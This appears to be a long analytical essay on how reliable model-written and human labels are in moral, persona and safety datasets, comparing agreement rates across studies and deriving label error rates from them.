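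In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave models descriptions of real people and asked which of two responses each person had preferred or given. A random guess would be right half the time.

| Data | What the model had to identify | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | the response that reflects a stated trait | 94.6% |
| PRISM | the chatbot reply that a user preferred | 72.8% |
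| OpinionQA | a person's answer to an opinion survey | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversations | a person's response to a news article | 59.1% |

The Reddit task is easy because one response openly matches the profile, for example by mentioning hiking when the profile mentions outdoor activities. *PERSONA*'s pairs may be closer to this than to the other three, since GPT-4 rewrote one answer in each pair to suit the profile. On PRISM, the source of *PERSONA*'s questions, GPT-4 was wrong about more than a quarter of the real users' preferences.

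Dong and colleagues also had three crowdworkers read each profile in 300 OpinionQA cases and vote on the person's answer. Their majority was right 190 times and GPT-4 was right 187 times. The crowdworkers were no better than the model at guessing a stranger's opinions from a profile, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that either is right. If the majority and GPT-4 agreed on 85% of these cases, about the middle of the range implied by *PERSONA*'s kappas, their error rates imply that both gave the same wrong answer on about 30% of the cases.

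The profile sometimes adds nothing. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right about 73% of the time whether it had the full profile or only the least informative feature. It was probably picking the reply that most people would like. On OpinionQA, the full profile raised accuracy slightly, from 59% to 63%. GPT-4's stated confidence was more useful. When it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right on 108 of 120 PRISM cases. A dataset builder could keep only these labels, but would have to discard almost nine tenths of the data.

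Newer models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested models on 240,458 answers and recorded attributes from consumer finance surveys, giving each model the respondent's profile. Always choosing the most common answer to a question was right 71.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 62.1% for GPT-6-Luna. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the rule can never predict an unusual answer. On F1 averaged over the possible answers, which rewards getting rare ones right, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.38 and the rule scored 0.32.

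A small model that Li and colleagues trained on 2.9 million survey examples beat the rule. On a sample of 20,000 records, it was right 74.4% of the time with the respondent's own profile, 71.2% with no profile, and 69.6% with somebody else's. The right profile therefore helped, but only by about three points over no profile.

Adding a persona sometimes reduces agreement. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without eight attributes of a real American respondent, over more than 70,000 cases. The persona gave no clear overall improvement and often reduced agreement with the respondent's own answers. Results for most questions hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in a few questions and in under-represented groups,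 so an overall agreement rate would hide them. Both models were small (Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B), so larger ones might do better.

*Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) suggests why imitators can agree and still be wrong. The researchers compared models playing members of a group with real members and with outsiders imitating them. Across four models and six measures, the models resembled the outsiders more than the real members in 23 of 24 comparisons when playing a White person, 18 when playing a person with impaired vision, and 16 when playing a non-binary person. The researchers propose that this happens because text mentioning such an identity is often about the group, and outsiders write much of it. *PERSONA*'s participants were presumably outsiders to most of the personas they played, so a model that had learned the outsiders' version would have matched them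 well.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from the real answers of 2,000 Integrated Values Survey respondents from 20 countries. A language model received each person's demographics and answers, and wrote everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that followed from the answers and one that went against them. This produced about 500,000 labelled pairs.

The researchers read 50 of the generated preferences themselves and judged 49 (98%) faithful to the survey answers, with a 95% interval from about 90% to nearly 100%. Of the 50, 39 mentioned the person's demographic details. The researchers also found a few misplaced details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The conversion from survey answers to preferences lost some information. In a test on five countries, a simple classifier identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the survey answers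 and 78% of the time from the generated preferences.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked residents of India, Brazil and Japan to compare two replies to the same dilemma, one from an ordinary model and one from a model trained on *PLURAL*, and choose the one more typical of their country's values. The estimated probability of choosing the trained model's reply was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though Brazil's difference from 50% could be due to chance. The researchers had selected dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the trained model's advantage is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

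That test concerns countries, though, and each label in *PLURAL* belongs to one person. A respondent may have told the survey that family matters a great deal and leisure very little. But the model can only predict whether that person would cancel a holiday to help a cousin move house, because the respondent never saw the question.

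## How agreement falls on contested questions

A persona label is hard to check because only one person could confirm it. Anyone can answer a moral dilemma, but people answer differently. Most agreement figures average over easy and contested items. The clearest evidence of how much agreement differs between them comes from studies in which people did the same task on both.

### Clear and ambiguous scenarios

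Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built MoralChoice, described in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, from ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". One part is meant to be easy and the other hard. For the easy part, GPT-4 wrote scenarios in which one of two actions breaks a rule and the other is obviously better. For example, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or speed up and hit them. For the hard part, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand and had an older OpenAI model write more like them, each with a detail that makes breaking the rule more attractive. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

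Three annotators from the labelling company Surge AI answered questions about which rules each action broke, such as whether it intentionally deceived someone or violated the law.

| | Clear scenarios | Ambiguous scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators gave the same answer | 83.2% | 69.8% |
| At least two gave the same answer | 99.3% | 94.5% |
| Two annotators match (calculated from the rows above) | 88.6% | 78.0% |

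These figures measure agreement among people. Scherrer and colleagues used the annotators' majority answers as the dataset's rule labels. They don't report how often those labels included the rule the model was supposed to build the scenario around.

Slight differences in annotation between the two parts probably widened the gap. For the ambiguous scenarios, annotators could answer "Unsure", which gave them one more way to differ. For the clear ones, they first said whether an action caused harm or violated trust, and went through the ten rules only if they said it did. Three annotators who say no about the driver who waits have therefore in effect agreed on all ten rules with one answer each.

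Other features of the dataset narrow the gap. Some of the "ambiguous" scenarios look fairly clear, such as one about a student who can either write a final paper or pay a friend to do it. The researchers themselves decided which scenarios were ambiguous. They asked annotators whether one action was clearly preferable, but only for the easy scenarios, where all three annotators gave the same answer 90% of the time.

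GPT-4 wrote 1,142 clear scenarios, and the final dataset contains 687 of them, or 60%. That figure isn't an approval rate, since the researchers also removed duplicates, near-duplicates and incoherent scenarios and don't report how many they dropped because annotators found them unclear.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compared people with models on ambiguous moral scenarios. The study narrowed the 680 scenarios to 302 and surveyed 132 people on 20 of them. It classified each scenario by the share of people who would break the rule (over 60%, under 40%, or "ambiguous" in between), then classified each model's answers the same way. For the best-aligned model from each of six providers, the two classifications matched on 35% to 65% of the scenarios. If the three classes were equally common, a random guess would match a third of the time.

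GPT-4o mini had the highest agreement, matching people on 13 of 20 scenarios, but with so few scenarios the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 82%. Sampling noise in the human judgments also explains part of the mismatch. Each participant saw only one version of a scenario, either the original or one of up to three variations. If the researchers spread people evenly over four versions, about 33 judged each original. A sample of that size from an evenly divided population would fall outside the "ambiguous" band about 30% of the time. Still, most of the 22 models usually followed the rule, and a model that does so firmly can't match people who are evenly split.

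### Relevant to the decision, or right?

In ValuePrism's main check, 97% of answers approved a value as relevant, sensible and reasonable. In a separate survey, Sorensen and colleagues asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they personally agreed with 683 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had generated for 100 situations. Each item received about 45 answers. Agreement averaged 81%, but ranged from 8% to 100% for individual items.

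| Situation | What GPT-4 wrote | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft | Encouraging people to guard against theft promotes personal responsibility | 100% |
| Sheltering or feeding a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851 | This shows compassion, whatever the person's legal status | 82% |
| Somali pirates ransom a ship to feed their families | The pirates see themselves as correcting economic inequality, a just cause | 24% |
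| Killing a potato to save a frog | Deciding which being lives could disturb the natural balance | 24% |
| Tipping a landlord | Tenants might have a duty to show gratitude | 8% |

The drop from 97% to 81% only roughly measures how much the question affected agreement, because the people and the situations also differed. Still, a drop makes sense, since an annotator could easily think gratitude is reasonable to mention when someone asks about tipping a landlord, yet disagree that tenants owe their landlord a tip.

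The most contested values are those with agreement rates near 50%. When the rate is as low as 8%, almost everyone agrees that GPT-4 is wrong. An average of 81% doesn't show how many values are near 50%. The average would be the same if 81% of people agreed with every value, or if everyone agreed with 81% of the values and nobody agreed with the rest.

Sorensen and colleagues also list values on which political groups differed most:

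| Situation and value | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Giving rich people's land to the poor: efficiency | 11 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Helping the fugitive: duty to protect life | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia: right to life | 19 of 19 | 9 of 14 |
| Giving people things for free: personal responsibility | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
| Hugging someone: social norms | 13 of 22 | 13 of 13 |

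These counts are too small to show much, especially since the researchers picked the largest gaps out of 683 values. Even if liberals and conservatives didn't differ at all, about one comparison in 400 would show a gap as large as the one for the fugitive, so chance alone could produce one or two such gaps among the 683 values.

Across the whole survey, the researchers found no significant differences between groups in 32 tests covering eight traits, such as age, religion and political orientation, after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, two tests had p-values below 0.05, both about who reported a missing perspective.

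These tests compare how often each group agreed overall, and the five political groups all averaged between 80% and 83%. They can miss disagreements over particular values, because two groups can agree with the same share of values but not the same ones. If conservatives reject the argument for land redistribution and liberals reject the one about personal responsibility, the two differences cancel out in the averages. A better test would look for values on which groups differ more than chance would explain, which would take more than 14 liberals and 3 conservatives per value.

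### The same dilemmas, different questions

MoralChoice and ValuePrism leave some doubt about whether the question asked or the material being judged lowers agreement. *Moral Safety in LLMs* removes most of that doubt by re-annotating 100 DailyDilemmas items, with the same three people answering several questions about the same items. GPT-4 had first rewritten each dilemma in the third person and removed demographic details, and people had reviewed the results.

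In one item, a teacher sees a close friend and colleague bullying students and can keep quiet or report it. Annotators judged which option was better for the friend and whether the text described the friend in good, bad or neutral terms. They also judged which decision was right, once from the dilemma alone and once after reading a bad consequence of each option.

| Question | Pairs that match | Fleiss' kappa | All three agree (calculated) |
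|---|---|---|---|
| Which option benefits the person? | 94–98% | 0.92 | 94 of 100 |
| Is the description good, bad or neutral? | 83–89% | 0.71 | – |
| What is the right decision, before reading the consequences? | 65–68% | 0.32 | 49 of 100 |
| What is the right decision, after reading them? | 66–69% | 0.36 | 52 of 100 |

For questions with two options, the last column follows from the pairwise rates. If all three people agree on an item, all three pairs match, and otherwise exactly one pair does. Before the annotators read the consequences, the pairs matched on 65, 65 and 68 of the 100 items, or 198 matches in total, so 49 items must have been unanimous. Three people answering at random would all agree on about 25.

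The annotators clearly understood the dilemmas, since they agreed almost completely on who would benefit. Their disagreement about the right decision doesn't seem to come from a lack of information either, because only three more items became unanimous after they read the consequences. They may have been reluctant to change their first answers, but it is more likely that they weighed the same facts differently. For example, someone can know that the teacher's silence is good for the friend and still be unsure how much loyalty should count against the students.

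The low agreement among people also affects how to read a model's score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the majority's second decision on 78% of the dilemmas. Its average agreement with a single annotator is between 62% and 77%, depending on how many of its mismatches fell on dilemmas that divided the annotators. Two people agree with each other 68% of the time on average. On this evidence, the model agrees with a person about as often as another person does.

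### Close comparisons

Zhang and colleagues also asked people to make some of the comparisons they gave models in Moral Composition Arena. Here is an invented example. One baker once ran into a burning shop to save a stranger, and told a customer that a stale cake was fresh. Another returned a lost purse and covered a sick colleague's shift. Who is the better person?

The researchers gave 25 people a questionnaire with 40 such pairs, ten of which they had chosen in advance for the analysis. In five of the ten, one person's record was much better, for example two extreme virtues against two minor ones. The other five resembled the example about the bakers, with one extreme virtue and a minor wrong against two minor virtues. In these close contrasts, model ratings of each person's separate acts added up to almost the same total. The researchers counted how often participants chose the person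 whom the ten models rated higher on average.

| | Clear contrasts | Close contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Single choices that match the models | 114 of 125 (91.2%) | 78 of 125 (62.4%) |
| Range over the five contrasts | 84–96% | 56–72% |
| Contrasts on which most people side with the models | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A builder who reported only the majority result would have a perfect score for both kinds of contrast. For the close contrasts, the individual rate has a 95% interval of 49% to 76%, which is compatible with no shared preference. The interval accounts for each person having answered all five close contrasts.

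The agreement rate across all ten contrasts is 76.8%, but that number depends on the researchers' decision to include five clear contrasts and five close ones. With nine clear contrasts for every close one, the same people and models would have agreed about 88% of the time, and with the proportions reversed, about 65%.

All these studies become easier to compare if the figures are converted to the same measure, the chance that two people give the same answer:

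| Question | Two people match |
|---|---|
| Which option benefits the person? (DailyDilemmas) | 96% |
| Does the action break a rule? (MoralChoice, clear) | 89% |
| Is the person's description good, bad or neutral? (DailyDilemmas) | 86% |
| Who is morally better? (clear contrasts) | about 84% |
| Does the action break a rule? (MoralChoice, ambiguous) | 78% |
| What is the right decision? (DailyDilemmas) | 66–68% |
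| Who is morally better? (close contrasts) | about 52% |

Agreement on descriptive questions stays fairly high even when the scenario is hard. Someone who is torn about assisted suicide can still say whether it is illegal, which helps explain why agreement drops only about 11 points on MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios. Agreement on verdicts varies much more with the material, falling from about 84% on clear contrasts to little better than chance on close ones. The comparison is rough because the studies used different annotators and the descriptive question had three options instead of two.

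### Labels on unanimous and split items

A model's label could match the majority view even on questions where two people often disagree. This can be tested with the blind relabelling of Moral Composition Arena's acts. Zhang and colleagues report how often the benchmark's labels matched the annotators' majority on all acts and on the acts where annotators were unanimous, so the match rate on the remaining acts can be calculated by subtraction.

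| Acts | Foundation label matches | Intensity label matches |
|---|---|---|
| All | 198 of 229 (86.5%) | 207 of 229 (90.4%) |
| Annotators unanimous | 182 of 202 (90.1%) | 187 of 191 (97.9%) |
| Annotators split | 16 of 27 (59%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Nobody flagged the act as ambiguous | 189 of 214 (88.3%) | 184 of 196 (93.9%) |
| Somebody flagged it | 9 of 15 (60%) | 23 of 33 (70%) |

When the three annotators split two to one between two intensity levels, the model's label matched their median about half the time, as a coin toss between those levels would. This doesn't show that the model labels such acts badly, because the median was the level that two of the three annotators chose, and another three might have favored the other level.

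Eighteen of the 22 intensity mismatches involve acts the annotators disagreed about, so most of these mismatches are probably borderline cases. Only 11 of the 31 foundation mismatches involve such acts, which strengthens the earlier suspicion that some of the published foundation labels are wrong.

Comparing annotators' answers revealed more ambiguous acts than asking annotators to flag them. The annotators disagreed about the moral foundation of 27 acts but flagged only 15, so at least 12 of the disputed acts went unflagged. An annotator who clearly sees an act as a matter of loyalty has no reason to suspect that another clearly sees it as a matter of care.

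### Panels of models

Having several people label every item is expensive, so dataset builders may be tempted to let a panel of models find the contested ones. Some already rely on panels for their labels. In *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote remarks about 34 identity groups in the voices of invented people, and several judges labelled each remark as hateful or not. The dataset has 791,000 labelled remarks, too many for people to have read. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of model judges to decide how AI agents had handled risky requests, and left outputs without a majority verdict out of its main results.

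This rule removes only disagreements among the judges. If an odd number of judges choose between "safe" and "unsafe", there is always a majority, however narrow. Models can also be unanimous where people are divided, as they were about the personalised replies in *From Feelings to Metrics*. In each of Zhang and colleagues' five close contrasts, all ten models, from nine companies, favoured the same person, while 28% to 44% of people chose the other one.

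Scherrer and colleagues (2023) found something similar on MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios. Most of the 28 models they tested were uncertain, but GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had clear and similar preferences, with pairwise correlations of at least 0.75. All four firmly declined to help the dying mother, for example. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences produced this consensus, but they didn't test this.

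### Consensus as a sliding scale

Sorting items into clear and contested hides the cases in between. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured consensus on a continuous scale, using posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict from their own lives and strangers say whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o mini reworded the posts to make it harder for models to recall the original threads. The researchers then kept only the roughly 7% of posts that the model no longer recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or 32 per dilemma on average.

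The consensus score is the share of commenters on the majority side, from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (everyone agrees). Russo and colleagues asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts from people and from the model. If 60% of the human verdicts and 90% of the model's verdicts are "acceptable", the gap is 0.30.

The average gap from people's verdicts was 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and 0.22 for a mixed panel of models. All of them came close to people's verdicts when 90% or more of the commenters agreed, and the gap widened steadily as consensus fell. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, it reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel.

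The gap would widen on contested dilemmas even if a model always gave the majority's verdict. It would be 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.50 where they split evenly, so a wider gap doesn't mean that the models choose the wrong side more often. A gap of 0.34 on an even split means that the model gives the same verdict about 84% of the time. The models' verdicts vary less than people's do, and Russo and colleagues found that on divided dilemmas the models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

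Chance also contributes to the difference. Two groups of 32 people, drawn from the same evenly divided population, would differ by about 0.10 on average, so even a model that reproduced human opinion perfectly would not have scored zero. Some of the human consensus may also be imitation, because commenters can read earlier replies before writing their own.

Telling the models to answer as people of different ages and genders, in the proportions found on the forum, produced answers slightly further from the human ones than the GPT models' ordinary answers. Together with the lack of group differences in ValuePrism's survey, this suggests that much of the disagreement about everyday dilemmas is within demographic groups rather than between them, although neither study tested this directly.

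Russo and colleagues also compared the values that people and models cited in their explanations, using Kaleido to extract them. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People drew on a wider range of values than models at every level of consensus, and the difference was largest on the contested dilemmas. A model that lists the values at stake in a contested dilemma is therefore likely to name the common ones and leave out others that some people would raise, such as inclusivity or child welfare.

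## How much label error the figures imply

An agreement rate doesn't measure how many of a dataset's labels are wrong, because annotators can make mistakes too, including the same ones as the model. A few assumptions are enough to estimate the model's error rate from agreement, and varying them shows how much the estimate depends on them.

### From agreement to error

Take a label with two options, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and suppose for now that every item has a correct answer. The model picks the wrong option on a share m of the items, and the annotator does so on a share h. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the annotator is no more likely to slip on the items the model got wrong than on any others. The two labels then match when both are right and when both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

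A = (1 − m)(1 − h) + mh

Solving for the model's error rate gives

m = (1 − A − h) / (1 − 2h)

If the person and the model agree on 90% of the items, the result depends on how careful the person was:

| Annotator's error rate (h) | Model's error rate (m) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 0% |

If the annotator errs on more than 10% of the items, the formula gives the model a negative error rate, so one of the assumptions is false. With more than two options, the formula changes slightly because two wrong labels may differ. With five options and h at 5%, the model's error rate is 5.3% instead of 5.6%.

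Dataset builders rarely know the annotators' error rate, h, but can estimate it from how often annotators agree with each other. Two people who each err on a share h of the items agree on (1 − h)² + h² of them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, pairs of people gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time, which implies that h is 6.4%. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them err on the same item, which would happen on about 1.2% of items. The three strongest models matched that majority 88.3% to 88.9% of the time, which implies error rates of 10% to 11%.

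The models matched the majority about as often as two people matched each other, but a person with an error rate of 6.4% would match an independent majority of three about 93% of the time.

People's mistakes can account for a substantial part of the disagreement. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), people and a model labelled the same 3,212 answers and agreed on 97.5% of them. Misreadings by people accounted for 19% of the mismatches, and misreadings by the model for 17%.

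### When both make the same mistake

The formula fails if the person and the model tend to be wrong about the same items. Let b be the share of items on which both are wrong. Without the assumption of independence, the relation is

m = 1 − A − h + 2b

Suppose again that agreement is 90% and that the annotator errs on 10% of the items. The model's error rate is 0% if the two never err together, 10% if they err together on 5% of the items, and 20% if the model repeats every mistake the annotator makes. 90% agreement is therefore compatible with any model error rate from 0% to 20%.

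The formula can fail badly on persona labels. In the opinion-survey test described earlier, crowdworkers got about 37% of the real respondents' answers wrong, and GPT-4 got about 38% wrong. If the two agreed on 85% of the cases, the formula for independent errors would put GPT-4's error rate below −80%, because it ignores how often both gave the same wrong answer.

Annotators who are asked to approve or reject a model's labels may repeat its errors by accepting wrong labels out of deference. Less careful checking therefore raises the approval rate and makes the dataset look better. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and annotators approve all the correct ones. The approval rate is 90% if they reject all 100 wrong labels, 95% if they accept half of them, and 100% if they accept them all.

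### How many ValuePrism items are bad?

In an approval check, annotators can reject a good item or approve a bad one, and they probably don't make both mistakes equally often. Estimating the share of bad items from ValuePrism's figures therefore requires assuming how often annotators notice bad items.

In the main check, 3% of individual answers were "no". If annotators had clicked "no" at random, with the same 3% chance on every item, all three would have approved 0.97³ of the items, or 91%, which is the figure Sorensen and colleagues report. The percentages alone could therefore come from a dataset with no bad items.

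The kappa of 0.04 is slightly above zero, so the rejections weren't quite random. If each item has its own probability of rejection, the variance of these probabilities is κp(1 − p), where p is the average rejection rate. For ValuePrism, that is 0.04 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.0012.

Suppose there are only two kinds of item. A share m is clearly bad, and annotators reject these items with probability r. They reject the rest with a low probability f, because they misread an item or have an unusual opinion. The variance of the rejection probability across items is then m(1 − m)(r − f)². The average rejection rate must still be 3%, so for any assumed r there is one value of m that fits. The same calculation works for valence, where 5% of answers were "no" and kappa was 0.12.

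| Chance that an annotator rejects a bad item | Bad values, rights and duties | Wrong valence labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 20% |

The reported kappas and percentages are rounded, so each estimate could be off by up to about a third. That error is small compared with the range of the estimates, which in the middle column runs from roughly 330 bad items to more than 8,000 across all 218,000 outputs.

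In most of these cases, the true error rate differs from the 3% rate of "no" answers. If annotators catch 90% of bad items, more than 95% of the items they reject are acceptable, and the true error rate is about a twentieth of the rejection rate. If they catch only 20%, the true error rate is higher than the rejection rate.

The published figures can't show which of the three assumptions about valence is correct, because all three predict the 87% unanimous approval that Sorensen and colleagues found. The number of labels that all three annotators rejected would be more informative. Out of roughly 21,000 labels, it should be about 120 if annotators catch 90% of wrong labels, 73 if they catch half and 34 if they catch a fifth.

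Counts like these cannot reveal errors that annotators approve at least as often as good items. If people approved GPT-4's plausible mistakes 97% of the time, like everything else, ValuePrism could contain any number of them without changing the approval rate or kappa. To measure how often annotators catch errors, researchers would have to plant some, as in the test of AI judges for household personas.

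In the earlier comparison with Kaleido, the two systems' valence labels conflicted on 18.1% of the items, but annotators' rejections added up to 14.3%. Even if every rejection fell on a wrong label, annotators caught at most about four in five of the wrong labels, so the estimate of 0.8% looks optimistic.

### What small samples leave open

A small sample gives only an imprecise estimate of the error rate, even if the annotators make no mistakes. The 95% intervals below use Wilson's method, which works well for percentages close to 0 or 100.

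Jotautaitė and colleagues report that GPT-4o's grades agreed with one author's in over 92% of cases, on a tenth of their 1,079 dilemmas. If each of the roughly 108 dilemmas counts as one case, the confidence interval for agreement runs from 85% to 96%, so GPT-4o's grades could differ from the author's on 4% to 15% of the dilemmas. If a case is instead an answer to one of the 20 questions, there are more cases. But answers about the same dilemma tend to be right or wrong together, so the interval would narrow less than if the answers were independent.

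In Value-Informed Actions, annotators judged 88% of 90 actions correct. The interval of 79% to 93% implies that between about 1,000 and 3,000 of the full 14,784 actions don't match the intended stance on the value. That interval accounts only for sampling error. If the majority answer that Shen and colleagues used was wrong 3% of the time, independently of the model, the range for the share of mismatched actions moves from 7–21% to 4–19%. The small sample therefore adds more uncertainty than the annotators' mistakes do, as long as those mistakes are independent. If the annotators overlooked the model's errors, the true share could be higher than 21%.

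### Wrong labels and disputed labels

The discussion so far has assumed that every item has a correct answer. This is reasonable for some questions, such as whether an explanation contradicts its label, but less so for whether Tomas should sell the fresh loaf at half price.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* asked three people what was right in 100 everyday dilemmas, and pairs of them agreed about 67% of the time. Suppose that every dilemma divides people in the same proportion, with a share q on the majority side. Two randomly chosen people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 67% if q is 79%. A label that always gives the majority view would match a random person 79% of the time. Judged against a single annotator, it would have an error rate of 21%, even though no other label would match more people.

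No set of labels can match a random person more than 79% of the time here, and the limit is that high only if every dilemma is equally divisive. At the other extreme, everyone agrees on 34% of the dilemmas and people split evenly on the rest. Two people still agree 67% of the time, but the best possible labels also match a random person only 67% of the time, because most dilemmas have no majority answer.

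Three annotators per dilemma aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because in both, all three should agree on about half of the dilemmas, as they did in the study. Researchers would need at least four answers per dilemma to find out whether the disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in some dilemmas.

This also affects the reference labels. If every dilemma splits people 79 to 21, the majority of three annotators differs from the majority of the whole population on 11% of the dilemmas. A model that always gave the population's majority view would match the annotators' majority label only 89% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched it on 78% of the dilemmas. With h at 11%, the formula gives an estimate of about 14% for how often the model departs from the population's majority view, compared with 21% for a randomly chosen person. If people are instead evenly split on two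 thirds of the dilemmas, those dilemmas have no majority view, so an error rate for them is meaningless.

Safety labels have the same problem. One common benchmark marks some personal accounts of accidents or past self-harm as unsafe, so a classifier that labels them safe scores lower. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes this labeling choice as a policy-level judgment without a clear consensus. An audit has to separate labels that break the benchmark's own rules, labels that most people would reject, and labels on which reasonable policies differ.

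### Audits of released benchmarks

Some researchers have measured how many labels in published benchmarks are wrong. Their results are a useful comparison for the estimates above, although few of the audited datasets are about morality and not all have labels written by a model.

Human labels are also open to dispute. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), who both have professional training in philosophy, relabelled 100 items from each of three parts of the human-written ETHICS benchmark. In the utilitarianism part, where the task is to say which of two scenarios is more pleasant, they disagreed with the crowdworkers' label on 19% of the pairs (interval 13% to 28%). Some of these disagreements may be differences of taste, since philosophers have no special expertise in what is pleasant. The two also judged that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology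 prompts needed more context to answer.

The audit that comes closest to a blind relabelling of a model's moral labels is about safety. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students judge, without seeing the original labels, whether prompts from the WildGuardMix collection were harmful. The students' labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of the 1,275 prompts. The researchers deliberately chose borderline prompts, so the rate for the whole collection must be lower.

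The formula can separate the students' mistakes from those in the original labels. The kappa between students was 0.55. If harmful and safe prompts were about equally common, two students agreed on roughly 78% of them, which implies that each student erred on 13%. The error rate of the original labels is then about 20%. Correcting for the students' mistakes therefore removes nearly a third of the apparent errors, but the original labels are still clearly less accurate than one student's.

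In a much larger audit, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks, most of which test reward models (which score other models' answers) or mathematics. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. A stronger model is normally more likely to choose the answer marked correct, so they flagged an item as probably mislabelled when stronger models were less likely to choose it.

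The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items, or about 5%. A model that reviewed the items judged 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the others to be wrong or a matter of opinion. These figures imply that roughly 6.6% of all the items are wrong or subjective, and that the method missed more than two fifths of those. The reviewing model may miss the same errors as the other models, so the true rate could be higher. In the safety subsets, the method flagged 164 of 4,091 items, or 4%.

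The rate depended strongly on how the benchmark's builders made the labels. Land and Bikel flagged 0.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, which have definite answers. They flagged 32% of a set of paired chat replies, where one reply was supposed to be better because the builders had used a model to insert factual errors into the other. People had verified that set, so evidently verified labels can still be wrong when the checkers don't notice that the labeling rule has failed.

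The estimated error rate also depends on who judges the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a test set of human preferences between chatbot replies and flagged 450 of its 8,552 pairs as suspicious. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the flagged pairs to be errors. When models from Meta and Anthropic were added, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in their confidence threshold for calling a label wrong. The share of flagged pairs counted as errors is therefore 42% by Gemini's judgment alone and 8% if all three models must agree.

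An audit outside ethics and safety found a rate close to that for the borderline WildGuardMix prompts. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), AI auditors flagged 279 of 1,047 answers (26.6%) in a test of medical calculations as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the auditors in all seven cases they reviewed.

| Dataset | Wrong or disputed labels | Basis |
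|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism, outputs | 0.15% to 3.9% | approval, with an assumed catch rate |
| ValuePrism, valence | 0.8% to 20% | approval, with an assumed catch rate |
| Value-Informed Actions | 12% (7–21%) | approval by a majority of three |
| Moral Composition Arena, intensity | 2% | all three blind annotators chose another label |
| Moral Composition Arena, foundation | 9% | all three blind annotators chose another label |
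| ETHICS, utilitarianism | 19% (13–28%) | two philosophers |
| WildGuardMix, borderline prompts | 27.5%, or about 20% after correction | six students working blind |
| Seven benchmarks, all items | about 6.6% | a model's review |
| The same benchmarks, safety items | 4% flagged | stronger models disagree with the label |

The lowest estimate of ValuePrism's label error rate, 0.15%, is below the rate for school mathematics problems with known answers. A low rate is possible because an output passed if annotators thought someone could find it reasonable. But in every case where people relabelled moral or safety items themselves, except for the intensity ratings, they found clear errors in at least 9% of the labels. The estimates that assume less attentive annotators fit these results better, especially for valence, where GPT-4 had to choose one of three labels.

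Filtering can reduce label error. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a model labels which of two outputs by AI agents is better. Filtering raised the labels' agreement with the majority of three people from 73.3% to 84.6%. If the two options were equally common, the formula gives a label error rate of about 23% before filtering and 14% after. Agreement among the people also rose, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.468 to 0.694, so the filters must have removed pairs that people find hard to judge as well as pairs with bad labels.

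### The effect on test scores

Suppose a benchmark with two-way labels has random errors in 10% of them. A system that is right 95% of the time gets credit when it and the label are both right (95% × 90%) and when both are wrong (5% × 10%), so it scores 86%.

| True accuracy | Score with 10% random label error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 74% |

Every gap between two systems shrinks by a fifth, so a five-point lead becomes a four-point lead. The order of the systems stays the same on average, but smaller gaps are harder to detect with a limited test. *BERT-as-a-Judge* uses the same relation in reverse to convert accuracy against a model's labels into accuracy against people's labels, and also assumes independent errors.

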